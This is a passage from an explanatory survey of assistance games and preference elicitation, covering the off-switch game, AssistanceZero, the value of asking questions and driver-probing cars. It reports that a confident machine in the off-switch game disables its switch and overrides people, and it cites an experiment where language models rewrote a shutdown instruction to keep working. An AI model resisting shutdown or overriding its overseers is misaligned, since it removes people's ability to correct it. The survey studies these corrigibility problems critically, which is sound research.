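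Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person likes staples slightly more. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, for a payoff of 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below a half, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00 at first, or 0.02 less. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to the person, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

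When people are trying to teach a machine, it can therefore draw the wrong conclusions if it assumes they are acting as they would alone. In the optimal solution to this example, the person makes one of each for any $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach led the robot to behave better than demonstrations that simply earned the most reward.

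To use the optimal pair of strategies, the person and the machine have to agree on it in advance. Nobody can program the person, so a real machine also has to work out which strategy the person is using.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this reasoning to a machine that can disable its own off switch. The machine moves first. It can act before the person can intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to press the switch. Switching off is worth 0.

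Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$. If the person knows which case it is and always allows the good action and stops the bad one, letting them decide is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If they err one time in five, the value falls to $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$, but letting them decide is still the best option.

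| | Probability of +10 is 0.6 | Probability of +10 is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide, no errors | 6 | 9.9 |
| Let the person decide, one error in five | 3.2 | 7.88 |

The machine gains from leaving the switch alone because the person's decision carries information about the payoff. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, letting them decide would have an expected payoff of half of −2, or −1, which is worse than switching off.

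Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a person who never errs decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. But the advantage can become tiny as the machine's uncertainty shrinks. If the machine's belief about the payoff is a bell curve with mean 5, the advantage over acting at once is about 2.0 when the standard deviation is 10 and only 0.004 when it is 2.

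They also give a formula for people who make mistakes. Let the belief have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The advantage of letting them decide is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's choice responds to what is at stake. The first term is what the machine gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the overruling were as random as a lightning strike.

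### When the machine becomes sure

In the right-hand column of the table, the probability of +10 has risen to 0.99. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 and letting the person decide is worth 7.88, so the machine overrides them. Because the person errs one time in five, the machine lets them decide only while the probability is between 1/3 and 8/9. It switches itself off below that range and acts without permission above it. At 0.99, it would defer only to someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

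The same result holds without a flat error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this model, a person who wrongly stops the +10 action one time in five wrongly allows the −20 action only one time in 17. Letting them decide is then worth 4.3 instead of 3.2 at a probability of 0.6. At 0.99 it is worth 7.91, still well below the 9.7 from acting without asking.

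Overriding people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. If the machine's belief is accurate, its overrides serve people better on average by their own standards. An accurate belief would also reflect common knowledge about people, such as that they don't want to be killed.

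The reply depends entirely on how accurate the machine's belief is. When the machine reports a 99 per cent chance that an action is good, the action must turn out to be good in more than 89 per cent of those cases, or the overrides do more harm than good. If the true figure is 60 per cent, each override turns an expected gain of 3.2 into an expected loss of 2. Once the machine has disabled the switch, the person can no longer correct the mistake.

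The game also treats pressing the switch only as evidence about the payoff, so the person's refusal carries no weight of its own.

An overconfident machine is hard to correct. A designer could make the machine less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it always defers, but a very underconfident machine isn't much use. In the example, always deferring lowers the payoff by 1.82 whenever the probability really is 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty loses more value when the machine has more actions to choose from.

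They also point out that the person is the machine's only source of information in this game. With another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Finding out for certain whether the action is good would be worth 6, compared with 3.2 for leaving the decision to someone who errs one time in five. So better sources of information can make deference less attractive in this game, even when the machine starts out very uncertain.

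### Wrong priors and wrong response models

Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that some ordinary programming errors remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch example, suppose the machine starts with a probability of 0.99 that the action is good, and the person, who errs one time in five, says "stop". By Bayes' rule, the probability falls only to 0.96, and the expected payoff of going ahead is still 8.8. If each "stop" were independent evidence, it would take three to change the machine's decision. If the programmer had left out the −20 case, the machine would attribute every "stop" to human error, however often the person repeated it.

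Carey therefore favoured systems that follow shutdown commands even if parts of the prior or reward function are wrong, as long as a weaker assumption holds, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

The response model can be wrong as well. In 2017, Milli and colleagues showed that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers what someone wants, and sometimes disobeys as a result, can do better than one that carries out every order literally. But the robot does worse if it is wrong about which features of the world the person cares about or how rational the person is, so they suggested erring on the side of obedience.

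A person who is still discovering their own taste is an especially hard case. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn by trial and error which option is best, while an assistant tries to help them choose. With a correct model of how they learn, the assistant improved the results for most kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed people already knew what they liked and made only random mistakes could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

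*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the assumed belief with preferences that a machine-learning model infers from choices. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables its off switch. If their rationality is limited, the machine reliably leaves the switch alone only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. This counts against the standard reward model, which outputs a single score. Representing uncertainty is not sufficient, though, because the machine in the right-hand column does so and still overrides the person.

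Some newer work tries to make the person's decisions more reliable instead. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) presents a method for choosing an assistant's proposals that accounts for how well the user will be able to evaluate them. In the off-switch example, halving the person's error rate to one in ten would raise the value of letting them decide from 3.2 to 4.6.

### Preferences that don't form a ranking

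The standard game assumes that the person can rank any two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption. Someone may be unable to say whether a job near their parents is better than a more interesting one abroad, yet not consider the two equally good. An annotator who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to the machine.

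This matters for the off switch, because the machine defers less to people who seem to make more mistakes. Suppose someone errs 5 per cent of the time on options they can compare, but 30 per cent of the questions concern options they can't, and they answer those at random. A machine that counts all of this as error will estimate an error rate of 18.5 per cent. If the action is good with probability 0.95, the machine will then override the person, although it should defer to someone with a 5 per cent error rate. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would prevent this mistake.

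Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to keep the machine from trading off shutdown against its task. If obeying "shut down" is worth 100 points, a task worth 101 justifies disobedience. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the machine first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No finite number of points can represent this ranking, which is why the title includes the word "non-Archimedean". They describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that shows why this is needed in practice. Language models learned that starting their next task would lead to a shutdown, and some, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote the shutdown instruction and carried on.

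Lexical priority solves the problem of vanishing deference because the machine no longer calculates whether to defer. The designer has to set this priority because, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to learn from preference data. Strict priority also makes the smallest increase in the probability of obeying worth more than any amount of progress on the task, so a machine unsure whether it had heard "shut down" would have a reason to keep asking.

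### Can anyone solve these games?

For years, researchers solved only toy versions of this problem. One obstacle is that the number of coordinator's rules grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. Five human actions and ten possible preferences give nearly ten million rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also works for people who aren't fully rational. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained agents alongside a partner who knew the task. The agents learned to ask questions without being explicitly rewarded for it, and human users scored significantly higher with an agent's help than alone.

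Laidlaw and colleagues used a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The person and the assistant can both place and break blocks in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct action earns one point and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), failed at this task. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal places most blocks wrongly and loses points, so it mainly learned to build little or nothing, which resembles turn-off. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that, unlike a shared payoff, this could give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

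In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the goal and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan ahead. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the person needed 158 block actions instead of 200. The best version of PPO built 7 per cent.

The simulated person also had to be realistic. Models that assumed near-optimal behaviour built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of five human players, recorded over 18 sessions. With this model, the person needed 179 actions instead of 245, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper saved only about four actions.

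Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

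This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a person's goal can work with a huge number of possible goals. But the test was fairly easy. The training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, so the prior was about right, and a misplaced block is simple to remove. Laidlaw and colleagues also had no full RLHF system to compare with, because RLHF didn't fit the task. They suggest training chatbots the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

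AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide one for a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Performance is measured by the assistance regret,

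$$\alpha \times (\text{total reward of the best fixed pair of policies}) - (\text{total reward actually earned}),$$

where a policy for the person maps preferences to actions and one for the assistant maps the person's actions to responses. Hindsight determines which pair was best.

The algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, with regret that grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57 per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies, regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, as in the pricing problem.

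In this method, the person plans for both players and rarely changes strategy, while the assistant adapts quickly to whatever the person is doing. Real people would probably not follow such an algorithm. The assistant also observes the reward after every round, which removes much of the difficulty of learning preferences.

The guarantee also assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so preferences may change from round to round but not in response to anything the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn if an adversary may choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person who isn't an adversary but comes to find 21 °C cold because the assistant has kept the room at 23 °C.

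## Asking questions: when one is worth its cost and which to ask

In an assistance game, the machine asks a question whenever doing so is part of the plan with the highest expected payoff. Few systems can compute that plan, so researchers in preference elicitation, the study of how to find out what people want by asking them, use simpler rules. Under most of these rules, the system weighs how much an answer would improve its decision against the burden on the person of giving it.

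### The value of an answer

Suppose a system may ask one query, $q$, before it makes a decision, $d$, on someone's behalf. Let $b$ be its belief about the person's preferences, $b_r$ the belief it would hold after the response $r$, and $\mathrm{EU}(d,b)$ how much it expects the person to value the decision under a given belief. The query's expected value of information is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q, b)\,\max_d \mathrm{EU}(d, b_r) \;-\; \max_d \mathrm{EU}(d, b).$$

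The sum is what the system can expect to achieve if it hears the answer first, and the last term is what it can expect if it decides without asking. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if the same decision would be best after every answer.

Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to favourite temperatures of 19, 21 and 23 °C. If it doesn't ask, its best setting is 21 °C, with an average discomfort of 1.33 degrees. If it asks, "Would you rather have 20 or 22 °C?", and $\beta = 1$, its best setting is 19 °C after the answer "20" and 23 °C after "22". The average discomfort falls to 0.98 degrees, so asking saves 0.35 degree-hours of discomfort for every hour the person spends in the room. If answering is as annoying as an hour spent one degree from the favourite temperature, the question isn't worth asking for a short visit, but it is for an eight-hour day, when it saves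 2.8 degree-hours.

The measure goes back to Howard (1966). *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used it to choose questions about prenatal testing. The two tests available at the time could cause a miscarriage, so the best choice depended on how a woman felt about that risk compared with the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors often avoided the issue by recommending a test to every woman over 35. The alternative was a long interview of "standard gambles", in which the woman chooses between some outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes.

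Chajewska and colleagues built a system that starts from the preferences of similar people. It asks about the gamble with the highest value of information, updates its belief and repeats. It stops once the expected loss from its current recommendation, compared with the best one for that person, falls below a threshold. They tested it on preferences that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 outcomes, but the system needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, because most of what a woman could have told it would not have changed the recommendation. With a stricter threshold it needed 5.9 to 9.0.

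The questions were also fairly easy. People make the most mistakes near the point where the two sides of a gamble seem equally good to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first question was on average 0.41 away from that point, and the third was still 0.13 away.

### Asking instead of probing

In the two-day thermostat problem, the assistant could learn only by changing the temperature and observing the reaction. Suppose it can also ask, before the first day, how much warmer or cooler the person would like the room, and that the answer is $\theta$ plus an error with variance 1. The answer cuts the assistant's variance from 4 to $4/(1+4) = 0.8$. If the assistant then sets the room to its new estimate on both days, the total expected discomfort is 1.6, plus the burden of asking, measured in the same units. The best silent probe gives a total of 5.75, so asking is better if its burden is below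 4.15.

The true total is even lower than 1.6. After the answer, the assistant usually has a reason to change the temperature on day one, and it learns more from the person's reaction. Counting this brings the total down to about 1.2.

The standard definition of the expected value of information (EVOI) compares asking with deciding at once, so it can mislead an assistant that also learns by acting. An assistant that ignored probing would expect a total loss of 8 without the question and 1.6 with it, so it would value the answer at 6.4. It would therefore ask even if the question added 5 to the loss, for a total of about 6.2, when probing without asking would have given 5.75. The assistant should compare asking with the best plan that doesn't include the question.

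Asking also spreads the discomfort more evenly than the silent probe, which was better for people who happened to want the change it made. Someone who wanted the room two degrees warmer and someone who wanted it two degrees cooler can both expect a discomfort of 1.6 plus the burden of being asked. Some people still end up worse off, because the error in their answer leads the assistant to change a temperature that was already about right. If being asked is no burden, about 32 per cent of people end up worse off, compared with 52 per cent for the silent probe.

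These results depend on how accurately people can answer. If the error in an answer has variance 4 instead of 1, the answer leaves a variance of 2, and the cost below which asking is sure to beat silent probing falls from 4.15 to 1.75. Many people could not say offhand how many degrees warmer they would like a room, though they notice at once when it is too cold.

### When one answer is not enough

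The simplest way to use EVOI is to keep asking as long as some question is worth more than it costs. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which this one-step rule stops too early.

There are seven possible outcomes, and the first six form a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, valuing each at about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, valuing each at about 0.05. The system doesn't know which pair the person loves. Six of its decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh always leads to the last outcome, which the person values at about 0.75.

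Without asking, each of the six gambles has an expected value of 0.35, so the system picks the safe option. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the person loves it, two pairs are still possible and the best gamble is worth 0.725, still less than the safe option's 0.75. If the person dislikes the outcome, the gambles are worth less than that. No single answer changes the decision, so the one-step rule gives every question a value of zero and the system asks nothing. But two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the expected value to 0.95. Subtracting 0.02 per question, as Boutilier does, would reduce that by at most 0.06.

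Boutilier therefore treats elicitation as a planning problem in which questions and decisions are both actions. It is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning that the system can't see the true state, here the person's preferences, and has to plan over its beliefs. Each belief has the value

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_d \mathrm{EU}(d,b),\;\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \gamma\sum_r P(r\mid q,b)\,V(b_r)\Big]\Big\},$$

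where $c(q)$ is the cost of the question and $\gamma$ discounts what comes later. The first option is to decide now. The second is to pay for an answer and continue from the new belief, with the right to ask again. The one-step rule uses the same equation but replaces $V(b_r)$ with the value of deciding immediately after the answer.

The one-step rule's failure to ask questions resembles turn-off but has a different cause. Unlike the cautious controller, the rule includes the value of learning, but only from one answer at a time. In Boutilier's example, the system would ask nothing even if asking carried no penalty. A designer could fix this by forcing the system to ask one question, much as setting a minimum size for the controller's action prevents turn-off. Whatever the answer, a second question would then be worth more than 0.02, so the system would continue asking without being forced.

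Planning several questions ahead is much harder computationally, and the person being asked bears the consequences of any errors. Boutilier approximated $V$ with a simple quadratic formula. His system asked few questions overall, but it sometimes got stuck in loops or asked about things that no longer mattered.

### Choosing which question to ask

Active preference learning usually runs as a loop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use it in *Asking Smarter Questions* to teach a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person.

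1. The system represents its belief by a large sample of possible preferences, such as different weights on keeping the mug upright and keeping it away from the laptop.
2. It draws up candidate pairs of options, in this case two paths for the arm.
3. It gives every pair a score for how useful the answer would be.
4. It shows the person the pair with the highest score and records which option they choose.
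5. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

The most common score is mutual information, which Merker and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues called *Asking Easy Questions*. Let $H$ be entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an answer that is certain. The score is

$$I(q) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[P(r\mid q,\theta)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(P(r\mid q,\theta))\big].$$

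The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew the person's preferences couldn't predict it, which happens when the person values the two options almost equally. The score therefore favours questions that the system can't answer but the person can.

For the assistant with three candidate temperatures, "18 or 24 °C?" scores 0.58 bits, "20 or 22 °C?" scores 0.32, and "20 or 20.1 °C?" scores about 0.002. The assistant can't predict the answer to the last question, but neither can the person, so the reply is almost pure noise.

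A mutual information score counts all uncertainty as equally worth removing, whether or not it affects the decision. For example, an assistant might control the heating in an old building, where it can't go below 19 °C, for someone who always answers correctly and whose favourite temperature is equally likely to be 15, 17, 19 or 23 °C. "Do you like it below 18 °C?" splits the possibilities in half, so it provides 1 bit of information. "Do you like it above 21 °C?" provides 0.81 bits. The first question scores higher on mutual information but has no value, because the assistant can do no better than 19 °C after either answer. The second reduces the average gap between the room's temperature and the person's favourite from 2.5 degrees to 1.5.

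EVOI avoids this mistake but takes far more computation, since the system has to find the best decision after every possible answer to every candidate question. It also has the opposite weakness of undervaluing questions that don't matter for today's decision but may matter for a later one, for instance if the building gets a new boiler.

### When recommending and asking coincide

A question's value for the decision is much easier to compute when the person answers by picking from a set of options, as on a shopping site. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) study such sets in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*. A set can serve as a recommendation, which is worth as much as the option the person picks, or as a query, which is worth as much as the best recommendation the system could make after seeing the pick.

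A set of options is always worth at least as much when used as a query as when used as a recommendation, because the system can respond to the person's pick by supplying it. If another option would be better after a pick, the system could have offered that option in the first place. Suppose the three-candidate assistant offers 20 or 22 °C, and the person always picks the closer one. The average discomfort at the chosen setting is 1 degree. But someone who picks 20 °C probably likes 19 °C, so setting 19 °C after that choice and 23 °C after the other lowers the average to 0.67 degrees. The assistant could achieve the same average by offering 19 and 23 °C and supplying whichever the person picks.

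Viappiani and Boutilier prove that this replacement never makes a set worse, so the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best set of that size to ask about. They subtitled the paper "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" The result is exact if people always pick the option they like best, and nearly exact if their errors follow the Boltzmann model.

With 506 options, finding the best query directly took two weeks of computation. Starting from some set and repeatedly applying the replacement took 0.05 seconds, though this may produce a set that is good but not the best.

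The thermostat does have a tradeoff, because the assistant picks one temperature and the person has to live with it. In Viappiani and Boutilier's setting, the person sees all the options before choosing and never has to take one they dislike. Their result also accounts for only the next answer, so it doesn't avoid the problem in Boutilier's ring example.

### How the scores compare in tests

Some questions take time to answer. To say which of two settings of a walking aid is better, for example, a person has to walk with both. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider assistive robots of this kind. The system has to learn both how a setting affects a given person's body and which effects the person cares about. For each question, the person tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one.

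One proposed method scores each candidate question by what its answer would do for later questions. The system first picks a group of settings near the boundary between those the person would prefer to the current one and those they wouldn't. For each question, it then simulates possible results, updates its models of what the person wants and how their body responds, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain about that group. A question can therefore score well by improving either model.

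In a simulation with 30 artificial users, learning to predict their preferences with an error rate of 10 per cent took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with mutual information and 413 with the boundary score. At two minutes per comparison, the boundary score saved 18.2 hours over random questions but still took almost 14 hours. Far fewer comparisons are enough if the system can ignore close calls. When it was tested only on pairs of options that differed at least moderately, the boundary score reached the same error rate after about 50 comparisons.

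Choosing questions by mutual information did worse than choosing them at random on the easiest comparisons, where one option was clearly better. It also did worse when users cared about the largest number of effects that Park and Collins tested. They suggest that this method concentrates on extreme regions where the possible preferences differ only because there are no data. The infomax method for language models wasted comparisons in a similar way.

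The ranking also depends on how the system will use what it learns. When it had to find the single best setting, mutual information and the boundary score performed about equally well after 1,000 questions. The boundary score did better when Park and Collins restricted which settings were available and had the system choose again without asking new questions, as it might have to with a new device. None of these users were real, so the experiments didn't measure how many questions people would tolerate.

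### What a question costs the person

The number of questions is a poor measure of effort if some take much longer to answer than others. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues timed people as they judged whether words were positive or negative (*Beyond Labels*, 2026). Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds on average. Picking the most positive of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds, and ranking all four and marking where the positive ones end took 17.3 seconds.

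They then used simulated annotators to see how many answers a system needs to classify words with 75 per cent accuracy.

| Type of question | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words needs by far the fewest answers, but it takes slightly longer in total than picking one. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose the type of question that yields the most bits of information per second. For this task, that was ranking ten words at a time, which made learning take less than half as long as with labels alone. With a different interface and different response times, picking one word out of two could be best. Their measure leaves out fatigue, which may matter when a single question takes about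 44 seconds. The task was also to learn how people in general see words, rather than what one person wants.

The wording of a question also affects the effort of answering it. Merker and colleagues' robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people usually attend to some aspects of the task and neglect others. It detects the neglected aspects, sets aside what it seemed to have learned about them, and asks about them. It can also tell the person what it is unsure about, such as the distance between the mug and the human, and ask them to focus on that.

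In a study with 12 participants, both changes helped the robot learn the task significantly better from ten questions. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload, but participants didn't significantly prefer them, and some disliked being told to consider one thing at a time. Simulations gave some support to this objection. Answers about a single feature were very informative at first but didn't show how to balance that feature against the others, so in some settings the robot's performance later declined.

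Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, add the person's recent experience to the price. Their system controls a home's heating and cooling as electricity prices change. It asks people to put a number on the difference between two conditions, for example how much money they would have to save to accept one degree more for an hour. That is easier to answer on a warm evening than in January. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two conditions, $x_i$ the conditions in hour $i$ and $D$ the distance between conditions, a question in hour $t$ costs

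$$c_0 + c_1\Big(D(x_0,x_1) + \min_{i\le t}\,(1+\delta)^{t-i}\big[D(x_0,x_i)+D(x_1,x_i)\big]\Big) + \frac{c_2}{1+e^{D(x_0,x_1)}}.$$

The constant $c_0$ is the burden of any interruption. The middle term is larger when the two conditions are very different from each other or from anything the person has experienced recently, and $\delta$ sets how fast experience fades. The last term adds to the burden when the conditions are so similar that the person can hardly tell them apart. The error in the answer follows the same formula without the last term.

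Perrault and Boutilier used weather and household data from Austin, Texas, to simulate 1,000 hours for users with different tastes. Each hour, the system considered asking one question, which compared the likely results of its two best actions.

| Strategy | Cost of questions | Total benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Never heat, cool or ask | $0 | $514 |
| Ask every hour | $348 | $664 |
| Ask when the value exceeds the cost | $58 | $892 |
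| Know the user's tastes from the start | $0 | $1,248 |

The system that compared value with cost asked about 180 questions. Its temperature choices were slightly worse than those of the system that asked every hour, but its users were better off overall because it bothered them much less. A third system asked every hour until it had asked 200 questions, and reached $861. That is close to $892, but the trouble came at the start and the benefit later, so when Perrault and Boutilier gave less weight to later hours, this system did slightly worse than doing nothing.

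The quota caused more serious problems when the season changed. In a longer simulation that went from winter to summer and back, the system with a quota had used up its questions by summer. The system that weighed each question's value against the burden of asking it started asking more often in summer, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the user's winter preferences.

If people give better answers about things they have experienced, the assistant may have a reason to create the experience before asking. Perrault and Boutilier give an example in which the useful question can be asked in only one state, and the best plan is to go there, ask and then move on. In a home, the assistant might warm the room to 23 °C for an hour so that it can ask about 23 °C. Even if the question is easy to answer, the person then also has to put up with the discomfort of the trial.

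With several people in the room, the system also has to decide whom to ask. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) study votes in which the system asks people for their first choice, then their second and so on, until the winner is certain. They compare the number of questions asked with the fewest that would have sufficed in hindsight. If the option with the most first choices wins, asking everyone for their first choice takes at most twice the minimum, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio. When lower choices also count, one of their methods stops questioning anyone who has already ranked every option that could still win. Like the EVOI rule, it skips people whose answers can't change the outcome, but it requires no prior belief about what they want.

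### Language models that ask before they answer

People usually leave most of the details out of their requests to a language model. Someone who wants a plan for a weekend in Lisbon may not say whether they like museums, how much they want to spend or how early they get up. The model can guess from what most people like, or it can ask. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out how many questions the model should ask.

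In their model, a task has $n$ yes-or-no details and there are two groups of users. A user belongs to the first group with probability $\alpha$. People in the first group tend to want "no" for every detail and people in the second tend to want "yes", but each detail departs from the group's pattern with probability $p$. The language model asks about $k$ details and guesses the rest. If it guesses $B$ of them wrong, the user's payoff is

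$$U = n - k - B,$$

so answering a question costs a user as much as one wrong detail.

Each answer also helps the model guess the other details. With $n = 10$, $p = 0.1$ and two groups of equal size, a model that asks nothing gets half the details wrong, for a payoff of 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average payoff to 7.4. A second question lowers the average payoff. If $p$ is close to one half, an answer barely helps the model guess the other details, and it is best to ask no questions.

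The best number can also be zero because one group is much larger than the other. If 90 per cent of users belong to the first group and $p$ is still 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Questions asked | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| One | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Three | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| One, then a second if the first answer is unusual | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

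A model that maximises average value across users asks no questions and gets nine out of ten details wrong for a typical minority user. This is the right choice by the standard of expected value, because asking one question would inconvenience the many majority users more in total than it would help the few minority users.

Park and colleagues consider only a number of questions fixed in advance, as in the first three rows. The last row shows what a sequential plan like Boutilier's can add. Most majority users answer only one question, while most minority users give an unusual answer and get a second question. Both groups do better than when everyone gets three questions. Compared with asking no questions, the average is only 0.4 lower, and the minority user's payoff rises from 1 to 6. The lower average seems a small loss if a developer cares at all about how payoffs are distributed.

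To represent that concern, Park and colleagues use a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to users with low payoffs, and a parameter sets how much. They tested it on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, with ten kinds of sushi and counting each question as equivalent to 0.3 wrong guesses. The best number of questions was four with no extra weight, nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and ten with a still stronger one, which meant asking every user about all ten kinds.

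In the theoretical model, as concern for the worst-off users increases, the best number of questions first rises and then can fall back to zero, because questions are themselves a burden. If a question is as burdensome as a wrong guess, asking about all ten details leaves every user with a payoff of zero. If it is only 0.3 times as burdensome, every user gets a payoff of 7. The model also assumes that all users find questions equally burdensome, but someone typing with one hand while holding a baby may well prefer a few wrong guesses to more questions.

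Park and colleagues penalize every wrong detail equally, but language models increasingly act as well as write, and when they act, their mistakes vary much more in severity. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure what the user means, and a question would take the user 30 seconds. If the output is a draft that takes a minute to correct, guessing loses the user an average of 12 seconds, so it is better than asking. If the model is about to book a flight and a mistake would take three hours to sort out, guessing loses an average of 36 minutes, so asking is better. A model that always asked or never asked at this level of uncertainty would be wrong in one of these cases.

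## Learning about people by acting on them

When a car needs to change lanes, the only way to find out whether the driver in the next lane will make room is to move and watch what they do. Human drivers often do this by drifting towards a gap, and engineers have built planners that do the same. The unknown in these planners is usually a trait of the other driver, such as attentiveness or willingness to yield. This trait serves as the preference parameter because it determines how the person will react.

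### Edging towards a driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a car that tests whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. Its reward at each step is

$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $b_t$ is the car's belief about the driver, $H$ is entropy, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions. The first two terms reward the car for every bit of uncertainty it removes, so this is an explicit method. The designer sets $\lambda$ by experiment, and a smaller value means more probing.

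The car also needs a model of how each kind of driver responds. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from people driving in a simulator, then made a version for distracted drivers by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. The car predicts how an attentive and a distracted driver would respond to each plan it considers, assuming for simplicity that the driver knows the plan in advance. The information term favours plans to which the two would respond very differently.

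Suppose the car considers an attentive driver and a distracted one equally likely. If it stays in its lane, either kind of driver carries on as before and the car learns nothing. If it edges over, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Observing the reaction removes an average of 0.40 bits of uncertainty. If the driver slows down, the probability that they are attentive rises to 82 per cent, and otherwise it falls to 11 per cent. If the car had already been 95 per cent sure that the driver was attentive, the same move would remove only 0.09 bits on average, so the car has less incentive to probe as it becomes more certain.

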